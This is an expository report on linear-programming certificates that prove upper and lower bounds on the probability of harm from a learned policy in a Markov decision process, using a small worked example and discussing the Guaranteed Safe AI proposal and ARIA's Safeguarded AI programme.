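# Checkable certificates that bound the probability of harm from a learned policy

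## What is claimed, and about which model

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that comes from training rather than from a programmer, such as a neural network that flies a drone or picks the next command for a software agent. Before the policy goes into service, someone may claim that it will cause harm with probability at most λ, for example 0.02. Test runs can support such a claim, and a proof can do more if there is a mathematical model of the policy and its surroundings. For one widely used type of model, the proof can be a list of numbers. A small program checks the list by adding, multiplying and comparing, so nobody has to trust the much larger program that found it. The technique draws on the older fields of probabilistic model checking, in which software computes how likely a modelled system is to meet a requirement, and linear programming, the mathematics of optimising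 under linear constraints.

Any such proof is a proof about the model. So it matters what the model contains, and also which policies the claim covers.

### States, actions and a rule for choosing

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and available action. That distribution depends only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next.

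The rest of this report uses one small example. A system works on a task in state s, where it can act cautiously or quickly. Either way, the task may end safely or enter a fault state, f. In f, the system can retry, which may return it to s, or override the fault and continue.

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| s | cautious | fault f with 0.05, safe end with 0.95 |
| s | fast | fault f with 0.3, safe end with 0.7 |
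| f | retry | back to s with 0.5, harm with 0.1, safe end with 0.4 |
| f | override | harm with 0.2, safe end with 0.8 |

The model represents harm as an unsafe state that is absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves it. A real system may do damage and then carry on as before, but making the state absorbing ensures that the damage still counts. The probability of ever entering the unsafe state, with no time limit, is its reachability probability.

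A policy is the rule that picks the action, possibly at random. Papers on the subject also call it a scheduler, a strategy or a controller. Parker (2011), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, calls it an adversary, a name that reflects the field's habit of considering the worst case. In his definition, a policy's choice may depend on the whole history. A policy is memoryless if its choice depends only on the present state. The learned policy in the example is memoryless. In state s it picks "fast" with probability 0.1 and "cautious" otherwise, and in state f it always picks "override".

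Fixing the policy leaves no choices in the model, so the policy induces a Markov chain, which has only states and transition probabilities. Under the learned policy, the chain moves from s to f with probability 0.9·0.05 + 0.1·0.3 = 0.075 and from f to harm with probability 0.2, so the probability of harm is 0.075·0.2 = 0.015.

The sum was short because "override" never leads back to s. The policy that always picks "fast" and "retry" can return to s repeatedly. Each round causes harm with probability 0.3·0.1 = 0.03 and starts another round with probability 0.3·0.5 = 0.15, so the probability of harm is the infinite sum 0.03·(1 + 0.15 + 0.15² + …) = 0.03/0.85, or about 0.035. In a large model with many interlocking loops, a computer has to solve a system of equations to get this probability. The rounds in this example eventually end, but some MDPs contain an end component, a set of states and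 actions within which some policy can remain forever, and the equations need extra care there.

### The same λ, three different claims

The claim "harm has probability at most λ" could apply to every policy the MDP allows, to the learned policy alone, or to every policy consistent with what is known about the learned policy.

Consider the every-policy claim. There are infinitely many policies, since they may randomise and remember, but the worst case needs neither. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, rely on a standard result that some memoryless policy without randomness attains the maximum. The example has four of those:

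| In s | In f | Probability of harm from s |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | retry | about 0.005 |
| cautious | override | 0.01 |
| fast | retry | about 0.035 |
| fast | override | 0.06 |

The every-policy claim therefore holds for λ = 0.06 and for nothing smaller. Checking it by listing the policies is hopeless beyond toy size, since fifty states with two actions each already give more than 10¹⁵ of them. The claim is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to examine the neural network. Retraining the network or tampering with its weights cannot invalidate the claim, as long as the MDP still describes what the actions do. The drawback is that the bound has to cover even the most harmful policy. In the example, this makes it four times as large, 0.06 instead of 0.015. The difference is often far greater. In an MDP for driving a car, some policy steers into the nearest wall, so the every-policy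 bound is close to 1 and useless. The claim is most useful where the surroundings limit the damage any policy can do.

The single-policy claim holds for λ = 0.015, but proving it requires knowing the policy exactly in every state. A policy for two states fits on one line, but a neural network that takes camera images as input has too many possible states to list, and even a small change to the network changes the policy. If further training moved the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.2, the figure would rise to 0.02 and the old proof would not apply to the new policy.

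For the partial-knowledge claim, suppose an analysis of the network shows that it picks "fast" with probability at most 0.2, but shows nothing about f. The worst policy that fits this description picks "fast" with probability exactly 0.2 and then overrides, so the bound is (0.8·0.05 + 0.2·0.3)·0.2 = 0.02. This bound covers the learned policy and every other policy that picks "fast" with probability at most 0.2. It depends on the premise about "fast", which checking the arithmetic can't confirm. For policies too large to tabulate, this is usually the claim to aim for, and most of the difficulty is in establishing the premise.

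Readers who see "harm at most 0.02" on a data sheet should ask which claim is meant, because in the example the single-policy and partial-knowledge versions are true but the every-policy version is false.

Some choices in an MDP may not belong to the policy. Parker lists other reasons for leaving a choice open: an unknown environment, components that run in parallel in no fixed order, unmeasured parameters, and abstraction, in which one state of a smaller model stands in for several similar ones. If the model contains such choices, fixing the learned policy does not yield a Markov chain, and a claim about "this one policy" has to hold for the worst way those choices could be resolved. In the example, the policy makes all the choices.

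### Who asks for such evidence

In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee. They ask for a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which supplies an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the example, the table of transitions is the world model, and "harm at most λ" is the specification. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability in the model never exceeds the stated value. Level 10 adds that people can read and follow the proof. They consider level 9 enough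 for formal proofs, because people can instead read the proof checker, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

They argue against relying on tests because testers can miss what users find. For example, users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, which followed months of evaluation. Tests can also miss rare harms. A policy with a 0.015 probability of harm per run has about a 5% chance of getting through 200 independent test runs without harm. Supporting a limit of 10⁻⁴ at the usual 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harm-free runs, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the tests.

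Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Human behaviour, for instance, can enter as an open choice, so that the proof has to cover every way people might act. The second is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. That is fair, but an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and their own illustration shows how quickly the chance of error grows with the number of steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model meets it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001 and a hundred steps, this bound allows a failure probability of about 0.01, two thirds of the example's total of 0.015.

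*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has since included the idea among its research directions, as "guaranteed safety by design". The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into it through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, described a "gatekeeper" workflow. AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for a proof, and train a policy suited to proof. The policy would go into use only if a formally verified checker accepted the certificate. His sample specification limits to 10⁻⁴ the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Plain reachability, as in the example, counts all harm, including harm that would have happened anyway, so an upper limit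 on it also limits Dalrymple's narrower quantity.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine learning because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the needed abilities would arrive without ARIA's money. His successor as director, Ammann, wrote the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), which moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof. A central hope of the original plan was timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann writes that this has become less likely, and that the programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, with £22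 million between them, on proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

Ammann still wants the tools to express upper bounds on the probability of harm, among other specifications, and certificates are still the evidence. But the programme's next results will concern the correctness of software. The demonstration promised in the first thesis, of a learned controller with a proven limit on its chance of doing harm, is now a lower priority.

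### Linear programs, duals and certificates

A certificate is data that comes with a result and lets the recipient verify the result without repeating the computation. Funke and colleagues take the idea from the literature on certifying algorithms, which uses certificates because verification software has bugs too. A certificate protects against these bugs because a wrong result goes unnoticed only if its certificate also passes the check.

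The policy itself makes a poor certificate. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that a recipient who gets only a policy still has to compute the probability in the Markov chain it induces. The recipient would rather have a set of inequalities to check by plugging in numbers, and linear programming supplies one.

A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that minimize or maximize a weighted sum while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. One example is to minimize 2x + 3y where x + y ≥ 4, x + 2y ≥ 6, and neither x nor y is negative. The values x = 2 and y = 2 satisfy these constraints and give a sum of 10, so the minimum is at most 10. Adding the first two inequalities gives 2x + 3y ≥ 10, so the minimum is exactly 10.

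The second half of that argument is itself a linear program, called the dual. Its variables are nonnegative multipliers, u for the first original inequality and v for the second, chosen so that the combined inequality gives the largest possible lower bound on 2x + 3y. This means maximizing 4u + 6v subject to u + v ≤ 2 and u + 2v ≤ 3. The solution is u = v = 1, with the value 10. Anyone can check the solutions to both programs by hand, so it doesn't matter whether they came from a good solver, a buggy one or a guess.

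Worst-case reachability probabilities are the solution of a linear program of this sort, with one unknown per state and one inequality per state and action. Funke and colleagues state it for a desirable "goal" state, but the same mathematics applies when the unsafe state takes its place, as it does here. Any list of numbers that satisfies the inequalities, optimal or not, gives an upper bound on the worst-case probability of harm from each state. That list is the value vector, z, and it can prove an every-policy claim.

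The dual has one unknown per state-action pair. Each solution is a visit vector, y, whose entries can be read as the expected number of times a policy uses each pair. It proves that some policy causes harm with at least a given probability. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a feasible z to certify an upper bound on maximal probabilities and a feasible y to certify a lower bound.

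## Writing a certificate that harm stays below a limit

A value vector for the example has two entries, z(s) and z(f), each claimed to be at least the probability of harm from its state. Each action available in a state sets a minimum for that state's entry. "Override" leads from f to harm with probability 0.2, so z(f) must be at least 0.2. "Retry" leads from f to harm with probability 0.1 and back to s with probability 0.5, so z(f) must also be at least 0.1 + 0.5·z(s), where z(s) stands for the risk from s. From s, harm can only come through f, which gives one inequality for "cautious" and one for "fast".

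| Action | Inequality | With z(s) = 0.06 and z(f) = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | z(s) ≥ 0.05·z(f) | 0.06 ≥ 0.01 |
| fast | z(s) ≥ 0.3·z(f) | 0.06 ≥ 0.06 |
| retry | z(f) ≥ 0.5·z(s) + 0.1 | 0.2 ≥ 0.13 |
| override | z(f) ≥ 0.2 | 0.2 ≥ 0.2 |

All four comparisons hold, so no policy causes harm from s with probability above 0.06. The certificate consists of just the two numbers. A short proof shows why these comparisons are enough to cover every policy.

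### The linear program

Funke and colleagues write the inequalities as Az ≥ b. The matrix A has a row for each state and action and a column for each state, leaving out the absorbing ones. In the row for state q and action a, the entry in the column of another state t is −P(q, a, t), where P(q, a, t) is the probability that a leads from q to t. The entry in q's own column is 1 − P(q, a, q), which is 1 unless the action can leave the system where it is. The number b(q, a) is the probability that the action leads straight to harm. For the example this gives:

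| State and action | Column s | Column f | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, cautious | 1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| s, fast | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| f, retry | −0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| f, override | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The row for "retry" is −0.5·z(s) + z(f) ≥ 0.1, which is the earlier inequality with z(s) moved to the left. The absorbing states need no columns because their values are known. Harm has value 1, so its probability goes into b unchanged, and a safe end has value 0, so it adds nothing to b.

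The linear program minimises δ·z subject to Az ≥ b, where δ is a list of positive weights, one per state. Its only solution is the vector of maximal reachability probabilities, whichever positive weights are used. With both weights equal to 1, the minimum in the example is 0.26, at z(s) = 0.06 and z(f) = 0.2. The weights must be positive because, with weight 0 on s, the objective would not depend on z(s), and any value of z(s) from 0.06 to 0.2 would be optimal.

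A recipient only needs a feasible vector, one that satisfies Az ≥ b. For instance, z(s) = 0.1 and z(f) = 0.25 also satisfy all four inequalities and prove the weaker limit of 0.1.

### Why every feasible vector is an upper bound

Take any feasible z and any policy, and follow the average value of z as the system runs.

1. Set z(harm) = 1 and z(safe end) = 0. The inequality for a state and action then says that the value of the state is at least the average value of the next state.
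2. The policy may choose at random, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. Since the inequality holds for each action in a state, it holds for every mixture of them, however the policy arrived at the mixture. The expected value of z can therefore stay level or fall from one step to the next, but it can't rise.
3. After n steps, the expected value has two parts. One is the probability that harm has already occurred, because harm has value 1. The other is the contribution of the runs that are still going. Runs that ended safely contribute nothing. So P(harm within n steps) + (contribution of unfinished runs) ≤ z(start).
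4. In the example, each step from s ends the run with probability at least 0.7, and each step from f with probability at least 0.5. At most 15% of the runs survive any two steps, and fewer than one in 10,000 survive ten. The contribution of unfinished runs shrinks to 0 as n grows, which leaves P(harm ever) ≤ z(start).

For example, under the policy that always picks "fast" and "retry", the expected value starts at 0.06 and is still 0.06 after one step. After two steps it is 0.039, made up of 0.03 for harm that has occurred and 0.009 for runs that are back in s. After four steps it is about 0.0359, of which 0.0345 is for harm. It converges to the true probability of harm under this policy, about 0.035.

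Funke and colleagues instead prove the result from the linear program. Suppose some feasible z were below the maximal probability in one state. With a large enough weight on that state and a weight of 1 on the others, the weighted sum of z would be smaller than that of the maximal probabilities. This is impossible because the maximal probabilities minimize the weighted sum for every choice of positive weights.

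### Every true limit has a certificate

If every policy causes harm with probability at most λ, some certificate proves it. The maximal probabilities of harm from each state form one. To see that they are feasible, consider a policy that takes action a in state q and then behaves as harmfully as possible. It causes harm with probability b(q, a) plus the average of the maximal probabilities over the next states. That can't exceed the maximal probability from q, which is the maximum over all policies, including this one. So the inequality holds for every state and action, and the entry for the start state is at most λ by assumption.

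If the claimed limit is false, no vector passes the check. Suppose someone claims a limit of 0.05 and submits z(s) = 0.05 and z(f) = 0.2. The check fails at "fast", which requires 0.05 ≥ 0.06. Lowering z(f) to 0.15 fixes "fast", which then requires only 0.05 ≥ 0.045, and "retry" still holds because 0.15 ≥ 0.125. But "override" now fails because it requires 0.15 ≥ 0.2. No other values work, because "override" requires z(f) to be at least 0.2, and "fast" then requires z(s) to be at least 0.06.

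A failed check means that the proposed numbers don't prove the claim. Showing that the claim is false takes other evidence, such as a visit vector. For example, the vector z(s) = 0.3, z(f) = 0.2 fails because "retry" needs z(f) to be at least 0.25, yet both numbers are correct upper bounds, since the true maxima are 0.06 and 0.2. The check tests each entry against the others, and 0.2 is too low for f when a return to s counts as a risk of 0.3. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, likewise warn that raising single entries can invalidate a valid certificate.

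### Certifying the learned policy

For the learned policy alone, there is only one inequality per state. The policy moves from s to f with probability 0.075, and in f it always overrides:

- z(s) ≥ 0.075·z(f)
- z(f) ≥ 0.2

The vector z(s) = 0.015, z(f) = 0.2 satisfies both conditions and certifies the limit of 0.015. It does not certify that every policy meets this limit, because "fast" alone would require 0.015 ≥ 0.06, which is false.

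The inequality for s is a weighted average of the two that the every-policy claim requires, with weight 0.9 on "cautious" and 0.1 on "fast". In any MDP, the inequalities for a memoryless policy are averages of this kind, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. A certificate for every policy is therefore also a certificate for each individual policy, though its bound is often loose. The single-policy vector fails if retraining raises the probability of "fast" to 0.2, because the inequality for s then becomes 0.015 ≥ 0.02, which is false.

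The partial-knowledge claim, which allows any probability of "fast" up to 0.2 and any choice in f, covers infinitely many mixtures in s, but the right-hand side of the inequality changes linearly with the mixture, so the worst case lies at one end of the range. It is enough to check "always cautious" and "fast with probability 0.2":

- z(s) ≥ 0.05·z(f)
- z(s) ≥ 0.1·z(f)
- z(f) ≥ 0.5·z(s) + 0.1
- z(f) ≥ 0.2

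The vector z(s) = 0.02, z(f) = 0.2 passes and proves the partial-knowledge limit of 0.02. It also covers a policy that changes its mixture from one visit to the next, as long as the probability of "fast" never exceeds 0.2. Checking only extreme cases also works for interval MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie between limits.

### Models in which a run may never end

The last step of the proof relied on every run ending. Funke and colleagues ensure this by assuming that, from every state and under every policy, the system has some chance of reaching one of the two absorbing states, harm and the safe end. In a finite model, this is equivalent to reaching one of them with probability 1. Under a memoryless policy, a finite Markov chain eventually settles in a group of states that it can't leave. Since an absorbing state can be reached from every state, the only such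 groups are the absorbing states themselves. Some memoryless policy minimizes the probability that a run ends, so the result extends to all policies.

Plenty of systems violate the assumption, because they can idle, wait for input or circle indefinitely. Consider a model with a start state u and a state w. From u the system goes to harm with probability 0.5 and otherwise to w, and w loops on itself for ever. The probability of harm from u is plainly 0.5. The inequalities are

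- z(u) ≥ 0.5 + 0.5·z(w)
- z(w) ≥ z(w)

The inequality for w holds for any value of z(w). Setting z(w) = −1 reduces the inequality for u to z(u) ≥ 0, so the vector z(u) = 0, z(w) = −1 passes the check and falsely certifies that harm is impossible. With z(w) = −3, even z(u) = −1 would pass. The linear program has no minimum in this model because a solver can decrease the sum without limit.

The unfinished runs cause the problem in the proof. Half of all runs stay in w forever, and because z(w) = −1, they contribute −0.5 to the expected value of z after any number of steps. This exactly cancels the 0.5 from harm.

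The state w with its loop is an end component that no policy can leave. End components with a way out are less of a problem. Suppose state f in the running example had a third action, "wait", which leaves the system in f. That would add the inequality z(f) ≥ z(f), which is always true, but "override" would still require z(f) to be at least 0.2. More generally, if the system can reach harm or a safe end from every state under at least some policy, then one of the most harmful policies reaches one of these outcomes with probability 1. Applying the proof to that policy alone shows that z is at least the maximal probability of harm. Falsely low vectors can therefore pass only if the model contains a trap from which neither harm nor a safe end is reachable.

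One repair is to remove end components before writing the inequalities. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) describes a reduction that merges the end components without an exit into the safe sink and shrinks each remaining one to a single state. This leaves the maximal probabilities unchanged. In the small model, w would become part of the safe sink and u would get the correct inequality, z(u) ≥ 0.5. The recipient then has to check that the merged model corresponds to the original. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* supplies a separate certificate for the decomposition into end components.

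A simpler repair for upper bounds is to accept only values between 0 and 1, which requires no change to the model. In the small model, z(w) is then at least 0, so z(u) is at least 0.5. A theorem about fixed points implies that this works in every finite MDP.

### The least fixed point

The Bellman operator Φ turns one vector of values into another. For each state, it computes the average value of the next state under every available action and keeps the largest. Harm always has value 1 and a safe end always 0. As a formula, for a state q that is not absorbing,

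Φ(x)(q) = maxₐ Σₜ P(q, a, t)·x(t).

A vector x is a certificate exactly when Φ(x) ≤ x in every entry. This is equivalent to the earlier list of inequalities, because the largest of several numbers is at most x(q) if and only if each of them is. For x(s) = 0.1 and x(f) = 0.25, Φ returns 0.075 and 0.2. Both values are lower, so x is a certificate. The new vector is also a certificate, and a tighter one. Applying Φ to it gives 0.06 and 0.2, which is a fixed point, meaning a vector that Φ leaves unchanged.

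Φ is monotone, which means that raising entries of x can never lower an entry of Φ(x). It also turns values between 0 and 1 into values between 0 and 1. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore apply the Knaster–Tarski theorem. It implies that a monotone function on such vectors has a least fixed point, which is the greatest lower bound of all vectors with Φ(x) ≤ x. The proof is short enough to give here:

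1. Let m be the vector whose entries are the greatest lower bounds of the corresponding entries of all certificates. There is at least one certificate, since a vector with 1 in every non-absorbing state always passes.
2. For every certificate x we have m ≤ x, so Φ(m) ≤ Φ(x) ≤ x. This makes Φ(m) a lower bound of all certificates as well. As m is the greatest one, Φ(m) ≤ m, and m is itself a certificate.
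3. Applying Φ to both sides gives Φ(Φ(m)) ≤ Φ(m), so Φ(m) is a certificate too and cannot be below m. Hence Φ(m) = m. Every other fixed point is a certificate, so it is at least m.

The maximal reachability probabilities are this least fixed point. The small model shows why it has to be the least, since every z(w) between 0 and 1 gives a fixed point there, with z(u) = 0.5 + 0.5·z(w). A run that loops in w never causes harm, so the correct value for w is 0, which is its value in the least fixed point. Any vector with entries between 0 and 1 that satisfies Φ(x) ≤ x is at or above the least fixed point, so it bounds the probability of harm under every policy, even if some runs never end. The theorem does not cover the false certificate because it applies only when the certificates have a greatest lower bound, and they have none if z(w) can decrease without bound.

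Only the lower limit of 0 matters for safety, because if a nonnegative vector passes the check with some entries above 1, lowering those entries to 1 leaves a valid certificate. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* therefore requires only nonnegative values and treats the two kinds of upper-bound certificate as essentially the same.

End components can still make a bound needlessly high. With "wait" available in f, the vector z(s) = 0.3, z(f) = 1 is a fixed point of the running example. Someone who solved the equations Φ(z) = z and took the first solution might report 0.3, which is a valid limit but five times the true maximum. A fixed policy gives a Markov chain, and *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (2025) shows that a Markov chain has only one fixed point once every state that can't reach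 the target has the value 0. If there were two fixed points, the gap between the greatest and the least would be largest at some state. That gap is the average of the gaps at the state's successors, so each successor must have the same gap. Following the transitions leads to the target, where the gap is 0, so the largest gap is also 0 and the fixed points are equal.

Setting the states that cannot reach harm to 0 isn't enough when the model still contains choices. State f can reach harm, so this step doesn't change it, and the "wait" action still allows extra fixed points. The usual remedy is again to merge states. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how each maximal end component becomes a single state that keeps all the actions leading out. In the example, merging just deletes "wait".

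The condition Φ(x) ≤ x has a counterpart in ordinary software verification. A proof that a program never reaches a bad state often uses an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that the program can't leave and that contains the start state but no bad state. *PrIC3* (Batz, Junges and colleagues, 2020) uses the same name for a vector x with Φ(x) ≤ x whose entry for the start state is at most λ. The two ideas coincide when λ = 0. If a nonnegative certificate gives the start state the value 0, its inequalities force the value 0 on every state reachable from it, so harm, which has the value 1, can't be reached.

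### Harm within a given number of steps

A claim that the probability of harm stays below a limit can be impossible to prove over an unlimited horizon. A system that causes harm with probability 0.001 at each step, and otherwise carries on, will eventually cause harm with probability 1. But its owner may only want to run it for a hundred steps, and the probability of harm in that time is about 0.095.

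A certificate for a limited horizon has one vector for each number of remaining steps. Write z₀ for the vector with no steps left, z₁ for one step left, and so on. With no steps left, harm can't happen any more unless it already has, so z₀ is 0 in every state other than harm. After that, each vector only has to cover one step more than the one before:

zₖ₊₁ ≥ Φ(zₖ).

Batz and colleagues prove by induction that zₖ is then an upper bound on the probability of harm within k steps, under every policy. The bound is correct for k = 0. If zₖ is at least the true maximum for k steps, then Φ(zₖ) is at least the true maximum for k + 1 steps, because Φ is monotone. The inequalities make zₖ₊₁ at least Φ(zₖ), so zₖ₊₁ is also an upper bound. The bound holds even when the worst action depends on how many steps are left, because Φ takes a new maximum at each step.

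For the system with a risk of 0.001 per step, the vectors zₖ = 0.001·k form a certificate because 0.001·(k + 1) is at least 0.001 + 0.999·0.001·k for every k. For a hundred steps, the certificate proves a limit of 0.1, a little above the true value.

In the running example, the lowest vectors that pass are these:

| Steps left | Bound from s | Bound from f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
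| 2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

The vectors for two and three steps are equal, so Φ(z₂) ≤ z₃ = z₂. Therefore z₂ satisfies the condition for an unlimited horizon, and 0.06 bounds the probability of harm over any number of steps. Batz and colleagues use this fact to search for invariants. Their algorithm adds vectors for more and more steps, keeps the start state's entry in each at or below λ, and reports success as soon as two consecutive vectors are equal.

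Traps cause no problem here. The looping state w has the value 0 with zero steps left, so the inequality for one step requires z₁(w) ≥ 0, which rules out the false value of −1. It also doesn't matter whether runs end, since the claim concerns a finite number of steps. But the certificate can be large, because a horizon of a thousand steps takes a thousand vectors unless a formula like 0.001·k describes them all.

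The same scheme works when the states form a continuum, such as the positions and speeds of a vehicle. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (2014) addresses reaching a target within a fixed time while avoiding forbidden regions. It uses one linear program per time step, and any feasible solution for a step is an upper bound on the best achievable probability of success from then on. But each program has infinitely many inequalities, one for every state and action pair, so nobody can check them one at a time.

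## Showing that a limit is exceeded or cannot be lowered

The value vector z(s) = 0.1, z(f) = 0.25 is a valid certificate for the running example, but its limit of 0.1 is well above the true maximum of 0.06. A recipient who sees only this vector can't tell how much of the 0.1 is real risk. If a solver finds no certificate for 0.05, that could mean either that the limit is false or that the solver isn't good enough. A visit vector y resolves both doubts by proving that some policy causes harm with probability at least λ.

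### Counting visits

Each entry y(q, a) is nonnegative and stands for the expected number of uses of action a in state q during one run. A system can't act in a state more often than it enters it. It enters s once at the start and again after half of all retries. It enters f after 5% of the cautious steps and 30% of the fast ones. Harm follows 10% of the retries and 20% of the overrides. This gives three conditions, which the vector with y(s, fast) = 1, y(f, override) = 0.3 and zeros elsewhere meets for λ = 0.06:

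| Concerns | Condition | Check |
|---|---|---|
| s | y(s, cautious) + y(s, fast) ≤ 1 + 0.5·y(f, retry) | 1 ≤ 1 |
| f | y(f, retry) + y(f, override) ≤ 0.05·y(s, cautious) + 0.3·y(s, fast) | 0.3 ≤ 0.3 |
| harm | 0.1·y(f, retry) + 0.2·y(f, override) ≥ λ | 0.06 ≥ 0.06 |

Some policy causes harm with probability at least 0.06, and the value vector z(s) = 0.06, z(f) = 0.2 proves that no policy exceeds 0.06. The limit for all policies therefore can't be lowered below 0.06. If a recipient has one vector that proves a lower bound on the maximum and another that proves a higher upper bound, the true maximum lies between the two bounds.

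In matrix form the conditions are yA ≤ δ and yb ≥ λ, with A and b as in the upper-bound inequalities. Here δ is 1 at the start state and 0 elsewhere, and yA means multiplying each row of A by its entry in y and adding up the rows. Take any nonnegative z with Az ≥ b. Then

λ ≤ yb ≤ yAz ≤ δz = z(start).

The second step uses Az ≥ b and the third uses yA ≤ δ. Every nonnegative upper-bound certificate therefore has a value of at least λ at the start state. The vector of maximal probabilities is one of these certificates, so the maximal probability of harm is also at least λ.

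### Farkas' lemma

That argument shows that an accepted y proves its claim. It doesn't show that every true claim has a y. For this, Funke and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. For any matrix M and vector c, exactly one of the following exists:

- a vector u ≥ 0 with Mu ≤ c
- a vector v ≥ 0 with vM ≥ 0 and vc < 0

The solution u and the multipliers v can't both exist, because vMu would have to be at least 0 and also at most vc, which is negative. One of them always exists, which is the harder half of the lemma. So if a system of inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers v that combine its inequalities into an obvious contradiction.

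The visit vector follows in three steps:

1. The maximal probability of harm is at least λ exactly when no z ≥ 0 satisfies both Az ≥ b and z(start) < λ.
2. Add a number t ≥ 0 as a scaling factor. The statement becomes that no z ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0 satisfy both Az − tb ≥ 0 and z(start) − tλ < 0. If t is positive, dividing by t gives back the first form. If t is 0, the second inequality would require a negative z(start).
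3. The pair (z, t) now plays the part of v in the lemma. Since no such pair exists, there must be a u, here called y. It satisfies yA ≤ δ and −yb ≤ −λ, which is the certificate.

None of these steps requires every run to end, so *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* states this certificate for models with end components too. If f had the extra action "wait", y(f, wait) would add equally to the visits and the arrivals, so it could have any value, but it would add nothing to the harm.

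### Recovering the policy

A policy can be recovered from its visit vector. In each state, the policy picks each action with probability proportional to that action's entry in y. If all of a state's entries are 0, the policy can pick any action there. The vector in the table gives the policy that always picks "fast" and "override". The learned policy has the visit vector y(s, cautious) = 0.9, y(s, fast) = 0.1 and y(f, override) = 0.075, which gives its action probabilities and its 0.015 probability of harm. Entries can exceed 1 because they are expected counts. For example, the policy that always picks "fast" and "retry" uses "fast" about 1.18 times per run on average.

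The conditions allow y to understate the visits. For example, y(s, fast) = 1 and y(f, override) = 0.26 satisfy them for λ = 0.052, which refutes a claimed limit of 0.05. The recovered policy, again "fast" and "override", actually uses "override" 0.3 times per run. Funke and colleagues prove that, when every run ends, the recovered policy's true counts are never below the entries in y, so the policy's probability of harm is at least yb.

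When a safety proof fails, the vector for 0.06 shows only that the MDP permits a policy with that much risk, and the learned policy causes harm with probability only 0.015. To show that the learned policy itself exceeds a limit, we need a visit vector of the Markov chain which that policy induces. For the partial-knowledge claim, the policy recovered from the vector has to satisfy the premise. The vector y(s, cautious) = 0.8, y(s, fast) = 0.2, y(f, override) = 0.1 gives a policy that picks "fast" with probability 0.2, which the premise allows, and causes harm with probability 0.02. That limit can't be lowered either without more knowledge of the policy.

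Reversing the inequalities gives certificates for two more claims. Funke and colleagues list all four for models in which every run ends:

| Claim about harm | Certificate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| at most λ under every policy | Az ≥ b, z(start) ≤ λ | z(s) = 0.06, z(f) = 0.2 proves 0.06 |
| at least λ under some policy | y ≥ 0, yA ≤ δ, yb ≥ λ | y(s, fast) = 1, y(f, override) = 0.3 proves 0.06 |
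| at least λ under every policy | Az ≤ b, z(start) ≥ λ | z(s) = 0.005, z(f) = 0.1 proves 0.005 |
| at most λ under some policy | y ≥ 0, yA ≥ δ, yb ≤ λ | y(s, cautious) = 1.03, y(f, retry) = 0.0515 proves 0.00515 |

The third certificate proves that no amount of retraining can achieve a limit of 0.001 in this MDP, so if a developer has been asked for that limit, either the system or the requirement has to change. The fourth proves that a policy with a risk of at most 0.00515 exists, and one can read that policy off the vector.

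### Lower bounds from value vectors

A visit vector gives a bound for the start state only. Chatterjee and colleagues prefer value vectors for lower bounds too, because a value vector bounds every state at once. The obvious condition is the upper-bound condition reversed, x ≤ Φ(x), where Φ is the Bellman operator. It holds when each state has some action that leads to an average next value at least as high as the state's own value in x.

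The condition x ≤ Φ(x) isn't enough to prove a lower bound when the process can loop. With "wait" available in f, the fixed point x(s) = 0.3, x(f) = 1 satisfies the condition, but the true maxima are only 0.06 and 0.2. The value 1 in f is justified only by itself, because waiting leads back to f. If each safe end is treated as an ordinary state that loops on itself, even the vector with 1 in every state satisfies the condition. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, x ≤ Φ(x) guarantees only that x is at most the greatest fixed point, which may be far above the true maxima, given by the least fixed point.

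The remedy is a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or ∞ as an upper limit on its distance from harm, counted in steps. Call an action supporting if the average x of the next state is at least the x of the present one. A lower-bound certificate consists of x and a ranking function r that satisfy three conditions:

- Every state has a supporting action, which is just x ≤ Φ(x).
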